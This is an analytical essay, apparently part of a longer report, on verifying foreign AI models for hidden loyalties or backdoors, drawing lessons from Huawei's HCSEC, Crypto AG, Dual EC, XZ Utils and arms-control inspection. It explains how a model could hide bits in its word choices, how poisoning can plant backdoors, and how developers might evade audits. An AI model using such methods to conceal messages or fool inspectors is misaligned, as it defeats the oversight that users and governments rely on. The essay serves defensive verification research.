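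British officials also visited Huawei's offices in Shenzhen and Shanghai. In Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei explained how it tracked software components from outside suppliers and presented evidence that its staff followed the process. The NCSC then picked a component itself, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, and had specific queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results listed an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some with known vulnerabilities, a problem that Huawei's presentation had not revealed.

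### Whether the inspected code was the code in use

An inspector who has read a product's source code still has to confirm that the binaries, the compiled files the equipment runs, were built from it. HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The centre therefore inspected incomplete code for about its first six years. The board gave an innocent explanation, but a team that wanted to hide something could have withheld code in the same way.

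Even with the full code, HCSEC had to rebuild each product in Banbury and get a binary equivalent to the one Huawei had released in China. This was very hard because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, many of its tools were long out of support, and some compilers could give different results from the same source. By 2018 HCSEC had managed a repeatable build of one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no operator could use that version in its network.

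By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds, and Huawei had promised to make matching possible for all official releases sold to British carriers from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of its build process. A match establishes only that the inspectors read the right code, and the HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that it does not assure that the code is secure or well made.

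In 2019 Britain's four operators had five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had to analyse different code for each operator, which added to its work. Huawei maintained that all five versions came from a single global product line. The HCSEC Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not use inspections from other countries.

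### Bad engineering and what it could hide

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. It found that the software of a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules prohibited certain unsafe memory-handling functions, but about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of functions on one public-facing circuit board were to unsafe versions. In some places a programmer had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the source code appear to follow the rule.

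The board thought that some developers might be actively hiding bad practice, but the NCSC wrote in 2019 and again in 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It attributed them to poor basic engineering and warned that a range of attackers could exploit them.

That judgement applies only to the defects HCSEC found. One of them could still be deliberate, since a careful saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like the others. A state also might not need to plant a flaw in software of this quality, because it could exploit the accidental ones.

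Repairs could create new problems. In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, and Huawei fixed them on time. But the fix included a new command that switched off a whole layer of protective checks. An inspector who had approved the equipment before the update would have had to inspect it again.

### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board advised that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. It lowered this to "limited assurance" in the *Annual Report 2018* and did not raise it in the next two reports.

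| Year of the work | Products examined | Matching source code to binaries | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product matched | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on further products unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, with disruption from Covid-19 | Eight builds met the requirement | Progress on particular faults, no overall improvement in quality |

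The board meant that the way Huawei developed and supported its products gave little confidence that anyone could manage the risks in the long term, not that British networks had become less safe. Even the limited assurance depended on HCSEC having found so many faults. The NCSC knew the installed equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it if necessary, but it did not know products that HCSEC had not yet examined nearly as well. Years of inspection lowered British confidence in Huawei's engineering but made it easier to keep using the equipment already installed.

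In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei acknowledged the concerns and cited a programme to transform its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The board was unimpressed because it had seen no discernible improvement from similar commitments Huawei had made since 2012.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government still thought it could manage the risk. It planned to keep Huawei out of the core of the 5G networks and limit it to a 35 per cent share, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions so that no supplier anywhere could use controlled American technology to make Huawei-designed chips without an American licence.

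The NCSC (2020) explained why the American sanctions changed its advice. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, or develop new chips and manufacturing tools with almost no American technology, which would normally take decades. HCSEC would then have to inspect equipment made in a hurry with untested tools. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in such equipment would be extremely challenging, and perhaps impossible. The sanctions also stopped Huawei from sending HCSEC the affected equipment or designs, because HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list.

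On 14 July the government banned the supply of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of 2020 and ordered the removal of all existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The oversight board had no input into the decision. The technical argument may not have been the only reason for the ban, since Washington had lobbied for one and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March.

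The terms of the ban do not suggest that anyone had found a backdoor. Operators could keep installed 5G equipment for up to seven years. The NCSC also allowed new Huawei equipment in fibre broadband for a transitional period, because the UK would otherwise have depended on a single established supplier. The UK had built up its inspection of Huawei equipment over ten years, and that inspection stopped being sufficient because the United States changed its export rules.

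HCSEC kept operating, and in November 2020 Huawei transferred it to a separate company that was not on the American list. But outsiders could no longer read its findings. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, drawing on Telegraph reporting, attributes the decision to stop publishing the annual report to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary.

### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's open doors

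In January 2003 Microsoft began its Government Security Program, which Shulman had in mind when he compared AI with Windows. Russia was among the first to join, and China followed within weeks. Approved officials could read most of the Windows source code, consult Microsoft's engineers and visit its headquarters. Microsoft later opened transparency centres, including one in Beijing, where visitors could examine code but not change it, on the company's own machines and under conditions it set.

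The main obstacle was the size of Windows, which by common estimates has about 50 million lines of code. A reviewer who read 1,000 lines every working day would need 200 years to read it once. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw in the file-sharing code of Windows versions that governments had been able to read for years. That access did not protect Russia's interior ministry, which reported about 1,000 infected computers. The ministry was partly to blame, because it had been slow to install a patch that Microsoft had released two months before the attack.

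Reviewers may also keep quiet about what they find. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it, which protects its own country's computers, or keep it secret to use against others. The American National Security Agency (NSA) kept the flaw behind WannaCry secret until somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. So if Russian and Chinese reviewers announced no backdoors, that is weak evidence that they found none. Access didn't make China trust Windows either, and in 2014 its central procurement office excluded Windows 8 from government computers.

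Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, offered more than Microsoft. After the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's products in 2017, Kaspersky opened a transparency centre in Zurich and moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland. Visitors could read the source code and past updates, compile the code, and compare the result with the product on sale. HCSEC had struggled for years to make the same comparison for Huawei's products.

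In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans. The department argued that the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate, and that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates. It did not base the ban on a backdoor in the code. Kaspersky complained that these concerns were theoretical and that the department had not taken up its offer of outside verification. But verification could have covered only the code Kaspersky had already written, not what the Russian government might one day order it to send.

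Three months later, Kaspersky used that power harmlessly as it left the American market. Its software deleted itself from many customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had sent emails about a transfer, but many customers were surprised that it happened without their doing anything.

### Crypto AG's secret owners

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments during and after the Cold War. Many buyers trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. American cryptographers then helped weaken the machines so that the two services could read the customers' messages. The BND withdrew in the 1990s, but the CIA kept its stake until 2018. Journalists from *The Washington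 Post* and two European broadcasters revealed the full story in 2020.

The customers had the machines in their own buildings and could open them, but that did not help much because the weakness was in the mathematics. The designers wanted the weakness to escape the usual statistical tests and to look like a mistake if anyone noticed it. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its messages had been readable. It kept buying from the company after an expert sent by the company blamed an old speech-scrambling device and gave assurances that Argentina's main machines were unbreakable.

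The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they distrusted the company's Western connections. They therefore avoided the weak design without having to find a flaw in the mathematics. Checking that their machines matched the approved design would not have protected the other customers, since that design was itself weak.

### A public standard and a stolen lock

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In 2006 NIST approved a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which cryptographers can "multiply" a point by a whole number but cannot feasibly work backwards. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

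1. The generator holds a secret number s. It calculates sQ and releases most of the result as random output.
2. It calculates sP and derives its next secret number from that.
3. Suppose somebody knows a number e for which P = eQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by e. Since e × sQ = sP, the result gives away the next secret number, and with it all later output.

Whoever chose the points could have done so in a way that let them know e. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but the standard stayed in force. NIST did not advise against using Dual EC until 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Any expert could see where a secret key would fit in Dual EC, unlike in Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, which also depend on one. But experts could not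 establish whether anyone had the key, and there is still no public proof that the NSA does.

The American company Juniper used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, with a Q of its own. It meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have made knowledge of e useless, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. If they knew the matching e, as they presumably did, they could decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper did not announce the discovery until December 2015. An inspector who had approved the firewall in 2011 would have had no warning of the change, which altered a single constant. Whatever the NSA had intended with Dual EC, anyone who could replace Q could exploit the weakness.

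### XZ Utils and the missing half-second

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Anyone could read its code, but one overworked volunteer maintained it. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, and by 2023 Jia Tan had authority to publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers.

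Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance that March while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He warned of it before the backdoored versions had reached the stable releases of the main Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Jia Tan put the script that activated the XZ backdoor only in the packaged releases, so people who read the code in the public repository would have missed it. Jia Tan disguised the rest of the backdoor as test data. Inspectors could not match Huawei's source code to the product because the company was disorganised, whereas Jia Tan deliberately used a similar mismatch between XZ's public code and its releases.

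### The deceptions nobody has found

A government cannot estimate from these cases how often inspection fails, because they are not a fair sample. Crypto AG's customers were exposed for decades before the public learned who owned the company, and XZ's backdoor was found because one engineer was curious about a delay. Other deceptions may have succeeded and remain secret. A government that finds a backdoor may also say nothing, so that it can feed false information to whoever is using it. Honest vendors who pass an inspection seldom make news. Controlled experiments like TrojAI exist partly because the detection rate can't be calculated from historical cases.

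### What changes with AI

HCSEC's best findings came from reading code. Its staff could count unsafe functions, match old library code to publicly known vulnerabilities, and recognise common kinds of mistake. The familiarity of these mistakes helped the NCSC judge that they came from incompetence. A model's weights can't be read line by line, so if a model writes worse code for one customer than for another, an inspector can't find the cause in the weights and judge whether it might be an ordinary programming mistake.

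Downloaded weights are easier to match to what was inspected than compiled telecom software, because the buyer runs the same file it inspected. Matching the weights to their training data is harder, because training is much more difficult to repeat than the software builds that HCSEC struggled for years to reproduce.

The great advantage with AI is that each test takes few resources. HCSEC needed a secure building, copies of the operators' networks and about 40 specialists to examine some 40 products a year. A ministry with a copy of a model can ask it a million questions, change one word and ask them all again, then do the same with a rival model for comparison. The inspectors of Huawei's equipment could not sample a base station's behaviour this way across all the conditions it might meet. Testing on this scale makes it more likely that somebody will notice an oddity like Freund's half-second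 delay, as Cohere did with Qwen's attempted upload. But such testing would not have exposed the backdoors in XZ or Juniper's firewalls to a tester who only watched for bad behaviour, because only someone with a secret could use them.

The same questions about owners and updates apply to AI. A hosted model can change as suddenly as Kaspersky's antivirus program did, but a buyer who holds the weights can keep using the version it tested. Kaspersky's customers could not keep an old version for long, because antivirus software without updates soon fails to recognise new attacks, whereas an older translation model will still translate.

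## How arms control handles instruments the other side might have rigged

Since the Cold War, arms inspectors have had to rely on instruments inside a rival's territory, and both sides have had reason to distrust them. The host fears that an instrument will collect secrets beyond the agreed measurement, while the inspector fears that the host has altered it to give false readings. Measures that reassure one side often alarm the other. For example, an inspector would feel safest with a sealed box that sent encrypted data home, but no host would want one on a missile base.

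### Signed data that the host can read

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, worked on this problem for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Each side would place seismometers on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. Ross Anderson describes the design in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. Engineers would fit the sensors in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibrations if anyone tried to dig them out.

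The data were easier to tamper with. A host that had just tested a bomb could replace the recording with one from a quiet day. Encryption would prevent this, but then the host could not tell what else the station was sending.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how a station can authenticate its data without keeping them secret. Suppose the station adds 16 zeros to each 48-bit reading and encrypts the result. The inspector decrypts each message and accepts it only if the decrypted text ends in those zeros. A host that invented a message would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. But if the same key encrypts and decrypts, the host cannot have the key in advance, because the host could then forge messages. The inspector has to hand over the key after each transmission, and until then the host has to trust that the message contains nothing extra.

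Two-key methods removed this delay. One key creates messages and the other only reads them, so the host can hold the reading key from the start. The host can then check every message before it leaves the country but cannot forge one.

Neither government could hold the key that creates messages, because a state could then disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official had defected and forged it. The designers therefore wanted the package to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it.

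By 1988 Simmons considered the problem solved. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he combined several authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. The parties could forge data undetected only if they all worked together. But he assumed the station itself measured correctly. A signature shows that nobody changed a reading after the device signed it, but a rigged sensor would produce false readings with valid signatures. Signed records of how a developer trained an AI model would have the same weakness.

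Sandia has continued to develop this approach. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, describes sensors that sign their data at the source and number each message, so an inspector can tell if one is missing. Opening the casing destroys the signing key. Another Sandia device, described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, signs the data before the host reviews them. The host can then black out sensitive parts without casting doubt on the rest. A developer might accept a similar arrangement for training logs that contain trade secrets, though an inspector would have to ask what had been blacked out.

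### Messages hidden in a signature

In 1978 the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without revealing where they were, as Simmons recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). Trucks, some carrying dummy loads, would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. Equipment in each silo would report only whether the silo held a missile. A Soviet-built component would sign the report so that Moscow could check it and the Americans could not forge it.

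Simmons realised that the signature could carry a message of its own. Suppose two signatures are both valid for the same report. The Americans check whichever one the device produces and find nothing wrong. But the Soviets have agreed that one signature means 0 and the other means 1, so they learn an extra binary digit. Ten such digits have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

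Some signature methods make such a channel easy to build because they use a fresh random number each time. The device can try one random number after another until ten chosen binary digits of the signature match the silo's address, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The result looks as random as any other signature. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular methods could potentially conceal a couple of hundred binary digits.

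The United States never used the scheme. Schmeh (2018), in *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, reports that experts had already approved it when Simmons found the flaw. The NSA accepted that his attack worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and by Simmons's account the government dropped the scheme because of its cost. Some details are uncertain because Simmons wrote the account Schmeh used about 20 years later, when he no longer understood some of his own notes. One of Schmeh's readers suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with another missile.

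*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message, so the device cannot hide information in its choice of signature. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed passing every message through the host, which would mix in its own random numbers. This would scramble any hidden message but still let the recipient confirm who had sent the visible one. Desmedt's method does not stop a device from leaking information in other ways, such as by varying when it transmits, so the host needs a separate defence against those. For a similar purpose, Goldwasser and colleagues advise that a client help choose the random numbers for training.

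A language model's text can hide far more than a signature can, because the model can answer the same question in thousands of ways. If a foreign model drafted a ministry's speech and chose between two equally good words in ten places, its developer could read ten binary digits from the published text. The ministry could do what Desmedt's host does and have its own staff or model reword the draft before publication.

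### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty that limits warheads requires somebody to confirm that an object is a warhead. Detectors can do this by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets of the design. The two sides therefore check the same detector for different things. The host certifies the detector, making sure that it is safe to use near a weapon and will release only the agreed information. The inspector authenticates it, making sure that it measures what it should and that nobody has tampered with it.

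These checks interfere with each other. If the host takes the detector away for a week to certify it, the inspector can't be sure that it comes back unchanged. The host, in turn, won't let the inspector take the detector home to examine after it has measured a warhead, because its memory may contain secrets.

Engineers developed the information barrier to deal with the host's fear. The barrier encloses the detector and its computer, which compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. This leaves the inspector with much less evidence that the device works as claimed. A host could program it to show green whenever a faint extra radioactive source was nearby, much like a backdoor in an AI model. The inspector could test the device repeatedly on known objects without activating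 this trigger.

Britain and Norway began working on these procedures together in 2007. They wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another country had dismantled one, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire such weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from a non-nuclear state called Luvania. The inspectors used seals, cameras and an information barrier to follow the dismantlement of a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In 2010 they swapped roles for a second exercise in Britain.

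Britain and Norway also designed the information barrier jointly and kept it simple enough for experts from both countries to understand fully. Joint design makes it harder for either side to hide something in the plans, though each still has to check that the finished device follows them. Even a correct green light would mean only that the container held the right material. A host could put a lump of plutonium in an empty bomb casing, pass the test and keep the real warhead.

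### Old chips and detectors without electronics

A modern processor has billions of transistors, and an inspector cannot examine them all. Researchers showed in 2013 that a saboteur could weaken a chip's random number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering the chip's visible layout. A rival could make such a change at the factory.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University suggested in 2019 that warhead inspectors use chips from the 1970s. They built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a processor released in 1975. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Its makers could not have rigged it for warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned, and each side can buy old stock from sellers it chooses. A host could still put a new chip in an old case, so inspectors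 would need to open some of the chips. The idea doesn't carry over to AI models, because they need far more computing power than a chip this simple to inspect can provide.

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that does not need an information barrier because it never records the secret. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares a suspect item with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

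1. The host secretly loads an array of detectors with the negative of the genuine warhead's radiation image. These detectors count neutrons by forming bubbles in a gel, so they contain no electronics to rig.
2. The inspector places the array behind the item and fires neutrons through it.
3. If the item matches the genuine warhead, the new bubbles fill in the negative, and every detector shows about the same total.

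Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles, and the genuine warhead would add 400 at a certain spot. The host loads 600 there in advance. If the item is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere, with random variation of about 32 either way, and learns nothing about the warhead. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 550 at that spot and bring the count to 1,150, which is clearly too high.

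The host could try to cheat by loading one array to match the genuine warhead and another to match a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which array goes with which item. The cheat would work half the time in one round, but the chance of it working in all five of five rounds is only about 3 per cent.

In 2016 a Princeton team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the idea on steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when their arrangement had changed. Sandia later tested a related method at another American weapons laboratory, using pieces of plutonium dioxide. Sandia's detector measures two objects through a patterned mask so that their signals cancel out if the objects are identical. It stores only statistical noise, so the inspector could watch the data live and perhaps run the measurement, as GlobalSpec reported. The Princeton method gives the inspector less control, because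 the host must prepare the detectors in secret.

Both methods depend on a genuine warhead for comparison. Inspectors could pick one at random from missiles on active duty, where a host would be reluctant to put a fake. A government checking a foreign AI model has no such reference, because it has no model it already knows to be loyal. A comparison could show that two models were the same, but both could have the same hidden loyalty.

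### Choosing devices at random

If one side builds the equipment, the other will suspect that the equipment has hidden functions. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a remedy called "cut and choose", in which one side supplies several devices and the other takes some apart. The inspector has to choose at random so the supplier doesn't know which devices to leave unrigged.

Suppose a fifth of the devices are rigged and the inspector dismantles ten. Each has an 80 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance of finding no rigged device is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. That figure assumes a large supply. If there are only 50 devices, ten of them rigged, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, because each clean device removed raises the proportion of rigged ones among the rest.

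A supplier could rig fewer devices to lower the risk of discovery, but then a rigged one would be less likely to go into use. Suppose the inspector dismantles ten of the 50 devices and picks one of the remaining 40 at random to use in the inspection. The supplier's best choice is to rig four. Even then, a rigged device would go into use undetected only about 4 per cent of the time, and the inspector would discover the rigging about 60 per cent of the time. Most governments would not take that risk if exposure would wreck a treaty.

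This reasoning assumes that the inspector recognises a rigged device after opening it. If a fifth of a large supply is rigged, the chance that ten inspections find nothing is 11 per cent. That chance rises to about 35 per cent if the inspector recognises only half of the rigged devices opened.

Randomly selecting copies of an AI model to inspect does little to reveal a hidden loyalty. The developer trains the model once and copies the file, so either all the copies have the loyalty or none do. If an audit can't find the loyalty in one copy, repeating it on other copies won't find it either.

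However, sampling copies can reveal substitution. If a developer secretly gave a different version to a fifth of its customers, ten customers chosen at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The customers would find the difference by comparing their files with the version inspectors had approved, even if nobody could say what the altered version was meant to do.

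An inspector could also sample the training data, but planted material can be too rare for this to work well. Anthropic's researchers needed 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor. If a training set of a billion documents included that many, an inspector who read a million documents at random would have only about a 22 per cent chance of coming across any.

### When inspection reveals too much

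Some arms agreements fail even though engineers could build the necessary instruments. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this to what inspection reveals. An agreement needs enough inspection to detect cheating, but inspection can also show a rival where the host's forces are weak or how to attack them. If the least intrusive inspection that would detect cheating reveals more than the host can safely give away, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

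The United States regarded promises to disarm as empty without adequate checks, while the Soviet Union considered inspection without disarmament "tantamount to espionage", in the words of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In talks on banning all nuclear tests, the United States reduced its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

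The superpowers made more progress where inspection revealed little. According to The Space Review, CIA director Richard Helms described photographic satellites in 1972 as the primary means of verifying that year's arms limits. Satellites let each side count missile silos without entering a base. Civil nuclear inspections also avoid most military secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors then check that nobody is using the declared facilities for weapons.

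AI systems are much harder to inspect from outside. Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification* that AI algorithms leave no obvious visible sign of what they are doing. Satellite images might reveal a large data centre, but not what the models inside are disposed to do. An inspector needs deep access to learn that, preferably to both the weights and the training data, and a rival developer has strong reasons to refuse such access.

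Unlike a warhead inspection, an inspection that hands over a model's weights gives the rival the whole model. The rival could run it, remove its safety limits or build on it, and the host could not take it back. The rival could also search it for inputs that make it fail and use them against the host's own systems. The training data could reveal how the developer achieved its results and expose private information about its customers. A government that uses the model in its armed forces might therefore refuse an inspection even if the model had no hidden loyalty.

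One objection to applying Coe and Vaynman's argument here is that developers of open-weight models have already given away the weights, so a rival learns nothing new by inspecting the file. This helps foreign buyers of Chinese models more than foreign buyers of American ones, since the leading American developers keep their best weights private. Training data remain a problem in both cases.

Another objection is that a sale differs from a treaty between rival armies. Huawei and Kaspersky opened their source code to inspectors because they wanted to keep their customers. An AI developer might likewise let inspectors examine a translation model whose secrets are mostly commercial, especially one it is about to replace. A government is less likely to allow inspection of its most capable system, because a few months' lead may have military value.

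Better technology can also make it easier to check a system without exposing its secrets. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union let Americans X-ray containers leaving a missile factory, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. An information barrier for AI might let the inspector's software examine a model's weights inside a sealed room and release only the result. Engineers are developing secure hardware that could help with such audits.

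A single verdict would reveal very little, but an inspector who could choose the questions would learn more with each answer. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry up to 1,000 bits, which is far too little to copy a model with billions of weights but enough to reveal a password or an important feature of the design. The host would therefore want to limit the number of questions and approve them in advance, but it could then train the model to pass them.

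The barrier also needs a test that a machine can score as pass or fail. Physicists can agree on the radiation that identifies weapons plutonium, but researchers have no comparable measurement for loyalty. The successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game relied on following up clues, and a barrier that released only a verdict would hide those clues from inspectors. The two sides might avoid some of this conflict by building and inspecting a system together, because neither would have to open its own model to the other.

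Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting only part of a system, because he thinks states are unlikely to grant access to all of its software. For an armed drone, inspectors would examine the code that controls its weapons and trace every command to its source. They would assume that AI controlled any part they couldn't inspect, such as the navigation software. If none of those parts could order the drone to fire, the inspectors could confirm that a person had to make that decision.

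The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. An army that bought a foreign drone could meet that standard for forbidden changes to the firing controls if inspectors checked them often enough. But the inspectors still wouldn't know whom the drone's other AI models served, and a disloyal model could mislead the person who decides whether to fire, even if it couldn't fire the weapon itself.

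## Checking how a model was made and which model is running

Inspectors who cannot test a model's loyalty can still check its identity and history. A foreign ministry that plans to rely on a rival's model needs to know whether the running model is the one inspectors examined, whether the developer trained it as declared, and whether the declared training was harmless. Existing tools can identify the running model fairly well, and researchers can now check the training history of small models. Even if both checks succeed, the training data may contain something harmful that nobody noticed.

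### Is this the model the inspectors examined?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 binary digits. If anyone changes a single weight, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An inspector who has examined an open-weight model can publish its fingerprint, and buyers can compare it with the fingerprint of their own copy. The comparison takes minutes, whereas British inspectors spent years trying to match Huawei's source code to its products.

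A matching fingerprint verifies only the file of model weights. A system's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, filters and search tools, and on the software that runs the weights, so the buyer needs fingerprints of those as well. Innocent changes also alter a fingerprint. For example, operators often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper machines. The buyer then needs either a new inspection or proof that the smaller file came from the approved one.

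If the developer hosts the model, the buyer has no file to check, and the developer could quote the approved fingerprint while running something else. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about what is running, addresses this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in a chip, where the chip's owner should not be able to read it, and publishes a matching key for checking signatures.
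2. When the machine starts, the chip takes fingerprints of the software it loads. That software then takes a fingerprint of the weights.
3. The buyer sends a new random number, so that the host cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints together with the random number. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built something close to an information barrier for AI. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. The developer loads encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. Neither can read what the other loaded, so the developer cannot train the model to pass the test. The environment runs the test, releases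 only the score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another such environment confirms that the weights match the audited ones before it answers.

The prototype ran a quantised version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's cloud. It produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while the unquantised model produced 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the unquantised model. Most of the difference came from having to use general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could cut the cost from 48 times to about five times.

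The quantised model used in the audit was also less accurate than the original, scoring 51 per cent against 59 per cent on a general knowledge test. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the quantised model as a valid approximation for the original. A rival state might disagree, because a developer could try to plant a behaviour in the original that disappears when the model is quantised.

### Checking the answers

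A buyer can also test whether a service's answers are consistent with the declared weights. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave measurably different answers. Quantisation or other cost-saving could explain the differences, so they are not evidence of sabotage. A statistical comparison like this would miss a provider that switched models for only a few selected requests.

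Checking individual answers requires recomputing them. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number. If the provider records those random numbers, a checker who has the approved weights can repeat the calculation and should get nearly all the same tokens. A different model would usually diverge within a few sentences. A ministry could have a checker recompute every draft of a negotiating position but only a sample of routine translations.

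This check is mainly useful when the developer keeps the weights private, because a ministry that had them could run the model itself. The developer would have to trust the checker with the weights, and the ministry would have to trust the checker's report. If the approved model has a backdoor, its answers will pass the check even when the backdoor is active.

### Was the model trained as declared?

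Training is a long series of small updates to a model's weights, each based on a batch of examples. Anyone who has the weights from before an update, the batch and the update rule can recompute the resulting weights.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check a model's training by repeating parts of it. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which examples it used between checkpoints. A verifier picks some segments of the run, repeats them, and checks that each ends close to the next checkpoint. The method was designed to catch people who falsely claim to have trained a model, or who take payment for training they did not do. These people want to avoid the cost of training, but a state hiding a loyalty might be willing to pay for several training runs.

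Proof-of-learning had weaknesses even for its original purpose. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that cheats could use little computation to forge records that would pass verification, and concluded that nobody yet knew enough about training to design a provably robust version.

Later schemes make it harder to cheat by fixing the order of events. *SciCheck* (2026) works roughly like this:

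1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, with a list of the batches used.
2. It publishes one fingerprint that covers all the segments in a stage of training. It can later reveal any single segment and prove that the segment was part of the original record.
3. Only then does a random number determine which segments the verifier will repeat. It can come from the next entry in a public blockchain, which the developer cannot predict.
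4. The verifier repeats those segments and compares the results with the saved weights.

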